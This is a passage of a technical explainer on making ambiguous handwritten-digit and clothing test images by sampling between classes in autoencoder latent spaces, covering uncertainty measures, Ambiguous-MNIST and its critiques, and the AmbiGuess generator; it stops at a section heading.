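# Ambiguous test images made by sampling between classes in an autoencoder's latent space

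## Ambiguous images, decision boundaries and autoencoders

An ambiguous test image plausibly belongs to more than one of the classes an image classifier must choose between. Researchers use such images to check whether a classifier, or a monitor for it, reports uncertainty when the image itself is unclear. Ordinary datasets contain few of them, so several groups have made their own with an autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The first network compresses an image to a short list of numbers, and the second rebuilds the image from that list. Given a list that lies between those of two classes, the second network can produce an image with features of both.

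A handwritten digit can have the right-hand curves of a 3 and left-hand strokes that nearly close them into loops, so that one reader sees a 3 and another sees an 8. A classifier trained on digits still has to output an answer. Its last layer, the softmax, turns the network's raw scores into ten positive numbers that add up to 1, one for each digit, and engineers read these as probabilities. A tester can use the image to check whether the network assigns similar probabilities to 3 and 8 or assigns 0.99 to one of them. Many systems also have a supervisor, a component that scores each input so that the system can reject predictions likely to be wrong. The tester hopes that this digit gets a worse score than a clean 3. Neither result means much unless the image really is ambiguous, which takes some care to establish.

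### True ambiguity and what resembles it

*Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) defines true ambiguity by P(c | x), the probability that an image x belongs to class c in the distribution from which the data come. An image is truly ambiguous exactly when at least two classes have a probability above zero. The definition does not involve a classifier. A soft label lists these probabilities, for instance 0.5 for 3 and 0.5 for 8, whereas an ordinary label names a single class. Under this definition, even a 3 with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being an 8 is ambiguous, so people who build test sets look for images whose two highest probabilities are close together.

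We can't look up P(c | x) in a dataset, because each image normally occurs once, with one label, and a single case gives no frequency. Weiss and colleagues instead use the judgement of a hypothetical expert with perfect knowledge of the subject, and argue that in a simple domain ambiguity to this expert is equivalent to ambiguity to people. Even for digits, "the probability that this is a 7" can refer to what writers meant or to what readers see, and the two are most likely to differ on unclear digits. In MNIST, the standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, the label is the digit the writer intended. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) point out in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* that a digit someone wrote as a 7 is a 7 by intent, although most people may read it as a 1. When they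 had people re-label part of MNIST, the majority reading differed from the original label for about 3% of the images. They had balanced that part between easy and difficult digits, so the rate for MNIST as a whole is presumably lower.

Ambiguous images are easy to confuse with mislabelled, invalid and out-of-distribution (OOD) images. A mislabelled image has a label whose probability is zero, such as a clean 3 labelled as an 8. An invalid image belongs to none of the classes, like a photograph of a shoe given to a digit classifier. An OOD image is unlike the model's training data but may be clear to a person, as a clean 3 on a striped background would be. An image can be both OOD and ambiguous. If a model was trained only on clean digits, a digit halfway between 3 and 8 has two plausible readings and is also unlike the training data, so a high uncertainty score could have either cause.

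The right response to a difficult image depends on what makes it difficult. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a system that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. If an image shows a type of implant that is rare in the training data, an expert can label it and the developers can train on it. If the image lacks the information needed to decide, the system should output a reliable probability so that the patient can choose whether to have further tests. If the uploaded image isn't an ultrasound, the system should refuse to answer.

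A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a particular classifier switches from one predicted class to another. On the boundary between 3 and 8, that classifier gives both digits the same probability, but people may not find the image ambiguous. Retraining the network from other starting weights moves the boundary without changing how people read the image. A badly placed boundary can run through clean 8s, or through smudges that nobody would read as a digit. Weiss and colleagues suggest that where a band of ambiguous images separates two classes, a good classifier's boundary runs inside the band, and that wherever a boundary runs outside it, the classifier gets some clear images wrong. *SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) used one classifier's output to guide a search for images near its boundary. One of its printed examples could pass for a 4 or a 9, but such a search doesn't guarantee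 ambiguous images.

### Two kinds of uncertainty and two scores

More training data could remove epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the input itself. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare predicting a coin toss with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may consider the two answers equally likely in both cases, but could look up the word in a dictionary and has no similar way to learn the result of the toss in advance. True ambiguity is a source of aleatoric uncertainty because even a perfect model can only assign probabilities where two classes overlap.

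The criterion of removal by more data is older than that survey. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, described epistemic uncertainty as the kind "which can be explained away given enough data". The criterion is imprecise in ways that matter for images between classes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that "reducible" is blurry, because two classes that overlap on one measured feature may be separable once another is measured. For a scanned digit, the order of the pen strokes might be such a feature. *Position* (2025), an essay on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes a dispute over models that are poorly suited to their task. Some researchers count the leftover uncertainty as aleatoric because that type of model can't reduce it, while others call it reducible because a better-suited type would remove it. If it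 counts as aleatoric, an image can be labelled ambiguous only because the model is weak.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) raises a sharper objection with a counterexample. All training data are at X = 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. The task is to predict the label at X = 1, which equals a hidden bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. By the usual mathematical measure, the uncertainty at X = 1 is wholly epistemic. Yet it stays at its maximum however much data is collected at X = 0, because those data carry no information about the bit, while a single observation at X = 1 removes it. Young concludes that "reducible" has no meaning until one says where the extra data would come from. Digits halfway between two classes are in a similar position. Ten times as many clean 3s and 8s may do very little to change how a classifier handles the halfway digits,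 whereas a modest number of labelled halfway digits might change it a lot.

Since P(c | x) equals P(x, c) divided by P(x), it is undefined where P(x) is zero. From this, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, infer that aleatoric uncertainty is meaningful only for inputs that the data distribution can produce. For a synthetic digit, the practical question is whether a person could have written it with a pen.

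The commonest score for aleatoric uncertainty is softmax entropy, which measures how evenly a classifier spreads its probabilities over the classes. If p_c is the probability for class c, then

H = −Σ p_c log p_c.

Entropy H is measured in nats with the natural logarithm and in bits with the base-2 logarithm. A classifier that puts all its probability on one class has H = 0. A split of 0.9 to 0.1 between two classes gives 0.325 nats, and an even split gives the two-class maximum of log 2, which is 0.693 nats or 1 bit. The maximum over all ten digits is 2.303 nats. An entropy well above 0.693 nats therefore means that the network has spread its probability over more than two classes, which a tester would not want for a digit that is either a 3 or an 8.

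An image can have high softmax entropy without being ambiguous. Mukhoti and colleagues found that softmax entropy is high for ambiguous images of a kind present in the training data, but arbitrary for out-of-distribution (OOD) images. Networks trained on the same data may give the same OOD image low, high or intermediate entropy.

Researchers usually compare supervisors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, because it does not depend on the score at which an engineer sets the alarm. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Here the positives would be ambiguous images and the negatives nominal data, meaning ordinary test images from the original dataset. Suppose two ambiguous images score 0.6 and 0.3 and two ordinary ones score 0.4 and 0.1. The ambiguous image scores higher in three of the four possible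 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 means the score tends to rank ambiguous images as safer than ordinary ones.

### Why an ordinary test set is not enough

Weiss and colleagues looked for ambiguous digits in MNIST itself. They ran an off-the-shelf classifier on the 10,000 test images and manually inspected the 300 with the highest softmax entropy. They judged 18 to be potentially ambiguous, and only a few of those clearly so. Some of the other 282 were invalid scrawls that don't represent any digit, while others were readable digits for which the classifier's prediction was uncertain.

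The count of 18 is the authors' own judgement, without a panel of outside readers, and it covers only 300 images that one classifier found difficult. It leaves out any ambiguous digit that the classifier labelled confidently, although testers want to catch this kind of overconfidence. The count therefore does not estimate how many ambiguous digits MNIST contains. It does show that selecting images by entropy finds mostly unambiguous ones, and 18 images are far too few to rank supervisors with any confidence. Corrupting ordinary images with noise or blur does not supply the missing ambiguous images, since the standard corruptions are designed to preserve the correct label.

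### Autoencoders and the path between two images

An autoencoder consists of an encoder f, which turns an image x into a code z = f(x), and a decoder g, which turns the code back into an image x̂ = g(z). Training adjusts both networks to make the reconstruction loss small, for example the squared difference between x and x̂ summed over all pixels, ‖x − x̂‖². The code is usually much shorter than the image, so the networks cannot copy pixels across and have to capture what varies between images. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, for example, and some of the autoencoders in this field use a code of two numbers. The space of all codes is the latent space.

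A plain autoencoder puts no constraint on where in the latent space the codes end up. A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds one. For each image its encoder gives the mean and spread of a distribution of codes, and training draws the code at random from that distribution. The loss then has two parts:

−E[log g(z)] + KL(f(x) ‖ p(z)).

The left-hand term is again a reconstruction loss, written as the negative log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original image. The right-hand term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a chosen distribution p(z), usually a standard normal. After training, one can draw a code from p(z) and decode it to get a new image. A regularized adversarial autoencoder goes further by pushing the codes of each class towards a separate distribution that the designer chooses.

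Interpolation means moving step by step from one code to another and decoding the points on the way. With z₁ and z₂ as the codes of two images, the points are

z = (1 − t) z₁ + t z₂, with t running from 0 to 1.

Applying the same formula to the pixels overlays the two images, with one fading out as the other fades in. Kang and colleagues compared the two methods and found that the pixel averages looked unnatural, while the images decoded from averaged codes stayed somewhat plausible throughout.

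The usual training objectives for autoencoders don't require codes between two images to decode to sensible images, as Berthelot, Raffel and colleagues (2018) observe in *Understanding and Improving Interpolation in Autoencoders via an Adversarial Regularizer*. They tested interpolation on 32-by-32-pixel pictures of a single line running outward from the centre. The pictures differ only in the line's angle, so a correct interpolation turns the line smoothly from one angle to the other by the shortest way. A plain autoencoder typically gave unrealistic pictures in between. A variant with dropout, which switches off random units during training, repeated the starting picture and then jumped to the final one. Another variant, trained to remove noise from its inputs, often superimposed the two pictures, which interpolation in latent space is supposed to avoid. The VAE's intermediate pictures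 tended to look like proper lines, but the angle wandered instead of changing steadily.

The VAE result matters because VAEs are a common tool for making test images. An image from halfway along the path can look entirely realistic without seeming to a person to be halfway between the endpoints. Berthelot and colleagues addressed this problem by adding a network that tries to recover the mixing proportion from a decoded image, and training the autoencoder to prevent it from succeeding. *Autoencoder Image Interpolation by Shaping the Latent Space* (2020) combines a similar term with two further losses that encourage smooth change. Both approaches reward realistic images but do not require that people could read them in two ways.

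### A worked example with two clusters

Suppose an autoencoder stores 3s and 8s, and only the horizontal coordinate z of the code separates them. Let the codes of the 3s follow a normal distribution with variance 1 centred at −3, and let those of the 8s follow the same distribution centred at +3. Weiss and colleagues use these positions as an illustration; theirs has a vertical coordinate as well, but it has the same distribution for both classes and cancels out. If 3s and 8s are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

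P(8 | z) = exp(−(z − 3)²/2) / [exp(−(z − 3)²/2) + exp(−(z + 3)²/2)].

Dividing through by the numerator leaves the difference of the two squares in the exponent. That difference is 12z, halved to 6z, so

P(8 | z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−6z)).

The probability is 0.5 at z = 0, 0.86 at z = 0.3 and above 0.99 at z = 1. Weiss and colleagues require the two class probabilities of their test images to differ by less than 0.25, so both must lie between 0.375 and 0.625. At the upper end exp(6z) = 5/3, which gives z = 0.085, and by symmetry the band of z values that meet the limit runs from about −0.085 to +0.085. Inside this band the entropy of the two probabilities is above 0.66 nats, close to the maximum of 0.693. The band takes up less than 3% of the distance between the two centres, and moving from one centre to the other in twenty equal steps lands in it exactly once.

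Very few training images fall in this band. At the midpoint, the density of each cluster is exp(−4.5) times its peak, or about 1%. The whole band holds roughly 0.08% of all codes, or one in 1,300. MNIST has about 6,000 training images per digit, so about nine of the 12,000 images of 3s and 8s would fall in the band if the encoder matched the intended distributions perfectly. Those nine may not be the unclear ones, because the training target sets how many codes fall in the tails of a cluster but not which images they belong to.

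Moving the clusters closer together would put more data in the middle. With centres at −2 and +2, the density at the midpoint rises to 13.5% of the peak, and the band widens to ±0.13. However, more codes of ordinary digits then cross the centre line, so a code near the middle is weaker evidence that its image is unclear. Keeping a clean gap between the classes avoids this but leaves the decoder with very little training in the gap.

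The formula for P(8 | z) applies to latent codes. It follows from where the designer placed the two clusters, so it would hold for any pair of classes, even if no real object could fall between them. Whether an image is truly ambiguous depends on P(c | x), the probability of class c given the decoded image x. The decoder that turns z into x was trained on almost no codes from the middle, so its output at z = 0 is extrapolated from the clusters on either side and can turn out in several ways.

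An image decoded from a point between two classes may be a convincing blend, like the digit at the start of this section. Weiss and colleagues show one in which the shapes of a 3 and an 8 merge into one figure. The image may also be an overlay of two objects, which they often saw when they moved from digits to small pictures of clothing. A shirt overlaid on a shoe may well make a viewer hesitate, but a camera would not record such an image. The image may instead show a third class, mainly when one autoencoder stores many classes. In a VAE trained on all ten digits, the straight path from the 0s to the 7s crossed the cluster of 4s, so a point between 0 and 7 would decode to a clear 4. The image may also be nonsense. One of their blends of 1 and 4 is close to this, since only someone who knows what to look for can recognise the two digits. A decoder that jumps abruptly, as the dropout variant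 did with lines, can also return an ordinary 3 or an ordinary 8 near the midpoint. The formula assigns 0.5 to the code at z = 0 in all these cases.

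## How Ambiguous-MNIST blends two digits and filters the results

Mukhoti and colleagues made Ambiguous-MNIST, a set of synthetic handwritten digits, for their 2021 work on Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), which uses two scores from a single network to tell ambiguous images from OOD ones. MNIST is a poor test of such a method because it contains so few unclear digits that a score that doesn't separate the two kinds of image can look as good as one that does. The group made more ambiguous digits by blending pairs of digits with a VAE. Not every blend is ambiguous, so they generated many and used several classifiers to decide which to keep.

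### From two codes to a labelled image

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) give the code for the pipeline in *Synthesizing an ambiguous version of MNIST step-by-step*. They trained one VAE on all ten digits, and it encodes each image as a latent code of 32 numbers. To make a blend, they encode two MNIST training images, average the two latent codes with randomly chosen weights, and decode the result. They also tried drawing latent codes from a standard normal distribution, but in the paper they describe only the blends. The weights can be very uneven, and a blend weighted 0.95 to 0.05 will usually look like an ordinary digit.

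The group also rescaled the brightness of the decoded images to match MNIST. Otherwise, a classifier could learn to recognise the synthetic digits by their brightness alone. On a scale from 0 (background) to 1 (brightest ink), the average shift needed to turn the decoded images' distribution of pixel values into MNIST's fell from 0.0058 after an initial correction to 0.0025 after tuning by hand. A classifier could still recognise the synthetic digits by other traces of the VAE, such as soft edges.

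The labels come from an ensemble of five LeNets, small convolutional networks that the group trained separately on ordinary MNIST digits. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the networks' softmax probabilities. For each blend, the group drew ten labels at random according to these averaged probabilities. If the ensemble gives 0.6 to 3 and 0.4 to 8, the ten labels will contain about six 3s and four 8s. The labels reflect the LeNets' output, which can differ from what people see. When Pavlovic and colleagues had people relabel part of the set, the most common label changed for about a third of the images.

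### What the two filters remove

The group wanted images that a person would recognise as a digit without being certain which one. To find them, they split the ensemble's uncertainty into two parts:

H[Y | x, D] = I[Y; ω | x, D] + E[H[Y | x, ω]].

Y is the class, x the image, D the training data and ω the weights of one network in the ensemble. The term on the left is the predictive entropy, which is the entropy of the networks' averaged probabilities. The last term is the expected entropy, found by computing the entropy of each network's probabilities and averaging the results. The mutual information I is the difference between the two, and it is zero when all the networks give the same probabilities.

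Suppose each of the four networks in an ensemble gives an image a probability of 0.5 for 3 and 0.5 for 8. The average prediction is the same, so the predictive entropy and each network's own entropy are both 0.693 nats, which leaves a mutual information of zero. This agreement on an even split suggests aleatoric uncertainty. Now suppose two of the networks give 0.99 to 3 and 0.01 to 8, while the other two give the reverse. The average and the predictive entropy are unchanged, but each network's own entropy is only 0.056, so the mutual information is 0.637. This confident disagreement suggests epistemic uncertainty.

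The group discarded blends with high mutual information, which here measures disagreement among five networks, to remove what they call "junk" images. A scrawl that resembles no digit tends to make the networks disagree, because the training data do not determine how to classify it. However, disagreement is not the same as illegibility. The five networks have the same design and learned from the same digits, so they may all give an even split for a smudge, which would then stay in the set. They may also disagree about a legible cross between a 3 and an 8, since MNIST contains hardly any, and the filter would then discard the kind of digit the group was looking for.

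An image with low mutual information can be clear or ambiguous, because the networks' predictions also match on a clean 3. The group therefore sampled the remaining blends class by class across the range of softmax entropies. This stratified sampling raises the share of unclear digits but deliberately keeps some fairly clear ones.

The VAE's encoder gives a spread for each image as a measure of uncertainty, but the group did not use it. The spread measures how precisely an image determines its code, and a crisp figure halfway between a 3 and an 8 could determine a halfway code very precisely, so the spread could be narrow even though the digit is ambiguous. Standard VAEs give unreliable spreads even in simpler cases. In *Remedying Uncertainty Representations in Visual Inference Through Explaining-Away Variational Autoencoders*, Catoni, Martos and colleagues (2024) trained one on patches of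 natural photographs and varied the contrast. The spread should widen as contrast falls, because the image carries less information, but in the standard VAE it did not follow this pattern. It did in their Explaining-Away VAE, which adds a single number that multiplies the decoder's whole output. They report improvements on corrupted and OOD images too. In all these cases the image carries less information or is unfamiliar, so it doesn't follow that the spread would also widen for a sharp, high-contrast blend.

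### Why the counts differ

In the paper, Mukhoti and colleagues report that Ambiguous-MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. They mix it one to one with MNIST to form Dirty-MNIST, which has 120,000 training and 20,000 test samples. On the download page, *DDU's Dirty-MNIST* (2021), Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues explain that the Ambiguous-MNIST training set contains only 6,000 unique images with ten labels each, and that each image-label pair counts as one sample.

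The released test set also has 60,000 samples, not the 10,000 given in the paper. If it too has ten labels per image, it contains 6,000 images, which brings the total to 12,000. This matches the audit by Pavlovic and colleagues, which found 10,608 unique images and 1,392 duplicates (nearly 12% of the total). The audit also found leakage between the training and test sets, so a network may have memorised some of the test images.

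The dataset contains repeated samples, so Mukhoti and colleagues advise splitting it only at multiples of ten to keep copies of an image on the same side of a split. Their software also adds a little random noise to every copy, because a program that chooses its own training data could otherwise recognise the copies and skip them. The released version of Dirty-MNIST has 70,000 test samples, and six in seven are ambiguous digits. An average over the whole test set therefore gives ambiguous digits more weight than an average over the even mix described in the paper.

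### What trained networks did with the images

Once the set was complete, the group discarded the five LeNets and trained new networks of three designs (LeNet, the larger VGG-16 and ResNet-18) on Dirty-MNIST. Softmax entropy was low for ordinary digits and high for the most ambiguous blends. Mukhoti and colleagues note that the blends have high entropy whatever the network's design. This is weaker evidence that the blends are ambiguous than it may seem, because the new networks learned from labels supplied by the discarded ensemble. A network trained on an image labeled 3 in six samples and 8 in four should output roughly those proportions, whether or not a person would find the image unclear.

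The group then gave the networks OOD images from Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. The entropies of the clothing overlapped heavily with those of the blended digits. With Fashion-MNIST as the positive class and Dirty-MNIST as the negative one, softmax entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.84 for all three designs. Half of Dirty-MNIST consists of ordinary digits, which are comparatively easy to rank below clothing. If the clothing had higher entropy than every ordinary digit, an overall AUROC of 0.83 would leave only 0.66 for clothing against blended digits.

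The decomposition also explains why a single network is unreliable on OOD images. If two images have the same predictive entropy under an ensemble, the one with higher mutual information must have lower expected entropy, since the two parts add up to the predictive entropy. At least one network in the ensemble must therefore give that image a lower entropy than it gives the other. Someone who trains a single network cannot know in advance whether it will do this.

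DDU also uses feature-space density to detect OOD images. An image's features are the outputs of the network's last convolutional layer. After training, DDU fits one normal distribution to the features of each class, then computes the density of the resulting mixture at a new image's features. If the density is low, DDU classifies the image as OOD and doesn't use the softmax output. If the density is high, it uses softmax entropy to determine whether the image is clear or ambiguous.

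| Network | AUROC of softmax entropy | AUROC of feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalization | 0.830 | 0.999 |

Both columns compare Dirty-MNIST with Fashion-MNIST. Density worked almost perfectly on the ResNet but less well on the other designs, which gave some clothing images features similar to those of digits. The ResNet has shortcut connections that carry information past its layers, and spectral normalization limits how much each layer can stretch distances. Mukhoti and colleagues argue that this combination keeps dissimilar images apart in feature space.

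The density values of ordinary and ambiguous digits overlapped, as expected for a network trained on both. A ResNet trained on MNIST alone might well give blended digits a low density, and DDU would then classify them as OOD rather than ambiguous. When the group trained networks on growing portions of Dirty-MNIST, density rose with the amount of data while softmax entropy stayed roughly the same. This is how measures of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, respectively, should behave.

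Another experiment tested how this confusion affects active learning, in which a program repeatedly chooses which unlabelled images an expert should label and then trains on the enlarged set. The group started with 20 ordinary digits and added five images at a time, up to 300, from a pool of 1,000 ordinary and 60,000 ambiguous samples. Test accuracy peaked at about 50% when the program chose by softmax entropy, but reached 70% after 240 images when it chose by feature density. On a pool of ordinary MNIST digits, both methods reached 90%, though softmax entropy needed 245 images and feature density only 160. An ensemble that chose by mutual information also did well on the ambiguous pool, while one that chose by predictive entropy did worse than DDU. That pool had sixty ambiguous samples for every ordinary one, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about less lopsided data.

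### The circularity objection

Weiss and colleagues argue that Ambiguous-MNIST can't serve as a standard benchmark for supervisors, because its makers selected the images by uncertainty scores. Many supervisors use the same scores or similar ones. For example, the pipeline favoured blends with high softmax entropy, which gives a supervisor based on softmax entropy an advantage over one that measures how badly an autoencoder reconstructs each image. An ambiguous digit that all five LeNets confidently classify as a 3 would expose a weakness of softmax entropy. But such a digit may not have got into the set, and if it did, its ten labels would probably all be 3. A tester can't tell from the final ranking how much the selection affected it.

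They also found that 37% of the supposedly ambiguous test inputs have unambiguous labels, and that classifiers were less uncertain about this set than about the one they built themselves. Some of the 37% may be slightly unclear digits whose ten randomly drawn labels happened to agree. If the ensemble gives an image 0.9 for one digit and 0.1 for another, the chance of ten identical labels is 35%, and at 0.95 and 0.05 it is 60%. Other images in the 37% are presumably clear digits that the stratified sampling kept on purpose. A tester who treats every image in the set as ambiguous will penalise a supervisor for accepting digits that are hardly ambiguous.

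Mukhoti and colleagues built the set to illustrate a failure, not to rank detectors, and this is the best reply to the charge of circularity. Weiss and colleagues accept that the set is valuable within the scope of that work. Showing that softmax entropy can't distinguish an unclear digit from a picture of a shoe requires digits with high softmax entropy, so selecting them by that score does no harm. The group also selected images by mutual information, which probably helped the rival ensemble that used it in the active-learning experiment, but not by feature density, the score the group was proposing. However, this reply covers only the original use, and other researchers have since adopted the set as a benchmark.

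### A benchmark for Bayesian networks

In *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs*, Borras, Wu and colleagues (2025) call Dirty-MNIST the "primary community standard" for testing the two kinds of uncertainty in Bayesian neural networks. Such a network stores a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed value. To classify an image, the network makes repeated predictions, here 100, each with a newly drawn set of weights. The draws work like the members of an ensemble, so expected entropy and mutual information apply in the same way. Borras and colleagues wanted to know how far they could quantize the network (store its numbers with fewer bits) before the uncertainty estimates became unreliable.

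The networks are trained on MNIST and Ambiguous-MNIST together, and their accuracy is measured on ordinary digits. Aleatoric uncertainty is evaluated by the AUROC for separating MNIST from Ambiguous-MNIST, and epistemic uncertainty by the AUROC for separating both digit sets from Fashion-MNIST. The following results are for networks with both the stored distributions and the weights drawn from them quantized.

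| Precision | Accuracy on MNIST | AUROC, Ambiguous-MNIST | AUROC, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 97.55% | 0.970 | 0.847 |
| 4 bits | 97.34% | 0.962 | 0.864 |
| 3 bits | 96.80% | 0.949 | 0.747 |

At 2 bits the network was guessing at random. The 3-bit network lost less than one percentage point of accuracy but became much worse at detecting clothing, which a test of accuracy alone would not have shown. The Fashion-MNIST figures are erratic, however. When Borras and colleagues quantized only the stored distributions to 3 bits, the AUROC rose to 0.931, well above that of the full-precision network, and it is unlikely that coarser numbers made the network better. The circularity objection is weaker in this study than in a comparison of supervisors, because the study compares levels of precision and every version of the network uses the same scores.

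The AUROC of 0.970 for Ambiguous-MNIST is harder to interpret. If the 37% of test images with unambiguous labels had the same entropies as ordinary digits, each would outscore an ordinary digit only half the time. Even with a perfect result on the remaining 63%, the AUROC could not exceed 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.5, or about 0.82. So the network must give many of those images higher entropy than ordinary digits. The images may be slightly unclear despite their labels, or the network may have memorised images that occur in both the training and test sets. It may also have learned to recognise VAE outputs, whatever digit they show. To test this last possibility, one could pass clear MNIST digits through the same VAE without blending them and see whether their entropy also rises.

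## AmbiGuess and its empty region between two classes

Weiss and colleagues published AmbiGuess, a generator of ambiguous images, in 2022, with a journal version in 2023. They designed it to avoid the circularity they criticised in Ambiguous-MNIST. They wanted varied images with soft labels, made without using the classifier under test or the kind of uncertainty score that supervisors use. This excludes producing many blends and using an ensemble to select among them. AmbiGuess instead arranges the latent space in advance so that a known region between two classes is almost empty, and takes its images from that region.

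### One autoencoder for each pair of classes

A single VAE trained on all ten digits doesn't have such a region, because a third class can lie between the two, like the 4s on the path from 0 to 7. A classifier could find and remove these 4s, but then the choice of images would again depend on a classifier.

AmbiGuess therefore trains a separate autoencoder for every pair of classes, using only images of those two. The autoencoder for 0 and 7 has no cluster of 4s for the path between them to cross. Images of two classes also vary less than images of all ten, so Weiss and colleagues expect these autoencoders to need fewer parameters and to train faster.

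The decoder can still produce an image that looks like a third digit. For example, a loop with a straight tail combines features of a 0 and a 7, but many readers would call it a 9. The soft label covers only the two classes in the pair, so it would give 9 a probability of zero.

### Three training steps

Each of these autoencoders is a regularized adversarial autoencoder (rAAE). For each class y, the designer chooses a target distribution p(z | y) that the codes z of that class should follow. The targets could be the two normal distributions from the earlier worked example, centred at (−3, 0) for the 3s and (3, 0) for the 8s. Other distributions also work, as long as the regions where each class has non-negligible density don't overlap.

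The rAAE has an encoder f, a decoder g and a third network, the discriminator D. The discriminator takes a code and a class, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. A high output means that the code resembles a draw from that class's target distribution, and a low output means that it resembles a code from the encoder. Every epoch, or pass through the training images, has three steps:

1. Encode each image x, decode the result, and adjust f and g to reduce the reconstruction loss.
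2. Draw codes z′ from the target distributions and encode some training images. Adjust D to tell the two kinds of code apart, which in the standard notation of adversarial training means reducing −log D(z′, y) − log(1 − D(f(x), y)).
3. Keep D fixed and adjust f to "fool" it, by reducing −log D(f(x), y).

Suppose the encoder places an 8 at (−1, 0). The target distribution for 8s hardly ever produces a code there, so the discriminator learns to give this pairing of code and class a low output. The third step then adjusts the encoder to move the codes of similar 8s to the right. If training succeeds, the codes of both classes follow their targets, the discriminator performs no better than chance, and very few codes remain around (0, 0). A standard VAE has no such gap, because its loss pulls the codes of all classes towards the same normal distribution.

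### Labels and acceptance checks

To label a new code z, AmbiGuess runs the discriminator twice, once with each class, and divides each output by the sum of the two:

P(3) = D(z, 3) / [D(z, 3) + D(z, 8)].

Outputs of 0.2 and 0.3 would give a soft label of 0.4 for 3 and 0.6 for 8.

Training involves chance and sometimes fails, so AmbiGuess discards any rAAE that fails either of two checks. In the first, the discriminator's accuracy at distinguishing the codes of real images from codes drawn from the target distributions must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Guessing gives 0.5, and a much higher accuracy would mean that the encoder has not matched the target distributions. In the second, the discriminator must give the correct class the higher output for more than 90% of ordinary labelled images.

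An autoencoder can pass both checks with many of its codes out of place. The best accuracy any discriminator can reach is 0.5 plus half the share of codes that are out of place. Even with an ideal discriminator, an accuracy of 0.6 therefore means that 20% of the codes are in the wrong place, and in principle they could all lie in the gap.

The 90% threshold is also low for clusters this far apart. With centres at −3 and 3, a discriminator that switched its prediction from 3 to 8 at 2.1 would be correct for about 91% of the images and pass the check. But the codes with evenly split labels would lie around 2.1, well inside the cluster of 8s. The accepted autoencoders were presumably much better than this, although the check doesn't guarantee it.

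### Drawing points from the gap

The simplest way to sample would be to pick random points between the clusters. Weiss and colleagues decided against this because equal distances in latent space don't correspond to equal changes in the image. In some areas a small step visibly changes the digit, while in others a long step changes almost nothing, so uniform sampling would return many near-copies. AmbiGuess uses this procedure instead:

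1. Restrict the latent space to a rectangle. Horizontally it runs from one cluster's centre to the other's, and vertically it extends five standard deviations above and below them. With the clusters at −3 and 3, the rectangle is 6 wide and 10 high.
2. Divide the rectangle into a grid of equal cells, and call the centre of each cell its anchor.
3. Label every anchor with the discriminator. If the two class probabilities differ by more than a threshold, give the cell a weight of zero.
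4. For each remaining cell, compute the norm of the decoder's gradient at the anchor, which measures how fast the decoded image changes there. Use this norm as the cell's weight.
5. Pick a cell with a probability proportional to its weight, then pick a point uniformly at random inside that cell.
6. Label this point with the discriminator, and discard it if its class probabilities differ by more than the threshold. Otherwise decode it and store the image with its soft label.

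The final filter is necessary because a point near the edge of a cell can have a less even label than the anchor.

This example uses invented numbers. A grid with 60 columns and 50 rows has cells 0.1 wide and 0.2 high. One cell runs from 0 to 0.1 horizontally and from 0.4 to 0.6 vertically, so its anchor is (0.05, 0.5). At the anchor, the discriminator outputs 0.32 for class 3 and 0.40 for class 8. Dividing each output by their sum, 0.72, gives probabilities of 0.44 and 0.56. Before rounding, these differ by 0.11, which is below the threshold of 0.25 for test images, so AmbiGuess keeps the cell.

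AmbiGuess finds a cell's weight by moving the anchor slightly and measuring the Euclidean distance between the old and new images. If a step of 0.01 to the right changes the image by 0.060 and a step of 0.01 upwards changes it by 0.025, the rates of change are 6.0 and 2.5, and the weight is their norm, √(6.0² + 2.5²) = 6.5. If the weights of all remaining cells add up to 1,300, each draw has a 0.5% chance of landing in this cell, so 10,000 draws would land in it about 50 times. They would land in a cell with a norm of 1.3 about 10 times.

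Suppose one of these draws is the point (0.08, 0.43), where the discriminator outputs 0.25 and 0.45. These normalize to probabilities of 0.36 and 0.64, which differ by 0.29, so AmbiGuess discards the point. It would have been acceptable for the training set, where the difference can be up to 0.4. At another draw, (0.02, 0.56), the discriminator outputs 0.34 and 0.38. AmbiGuess decodes this point and labels the image 0.47 for 3 and 0.53 for 8.

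Implementers have to choose the grid carefully. If the discriminator's labels matched the formula for P(8 | z) from the worked example, only anchors within 0.085 of the centre line would meet the test threshold. A grid with an even number of columns has no anchor on the centre line, so it would need at least 36 columns to keep any cells. A discriminator whose outputs change more gradually would allow a coarser grid.

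The height of the rectangle is questionable. Areas more than three standard deviations above or below the centres make up 40% of it, but only about 0.3% of the codes in either cluster lie that far out. The decoder has had almost no training there, even less than in the gap. The gradient weights make these areas less likely to be sampled if the decoder's output is nearly constant there, but it may not be.

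Weighting by the gradient produces images whose pixels differ, but people may not see much difference between them. Moving a thin stroke sideways by one pixel changes many pixels but not how anyone reads the digit. The gradient's norm is also high wherever the decoder jumps from an ordinary 3 to an ordinary 8, so the places where convincing blends are least likely get high weights.

### What the labels mean in the gap

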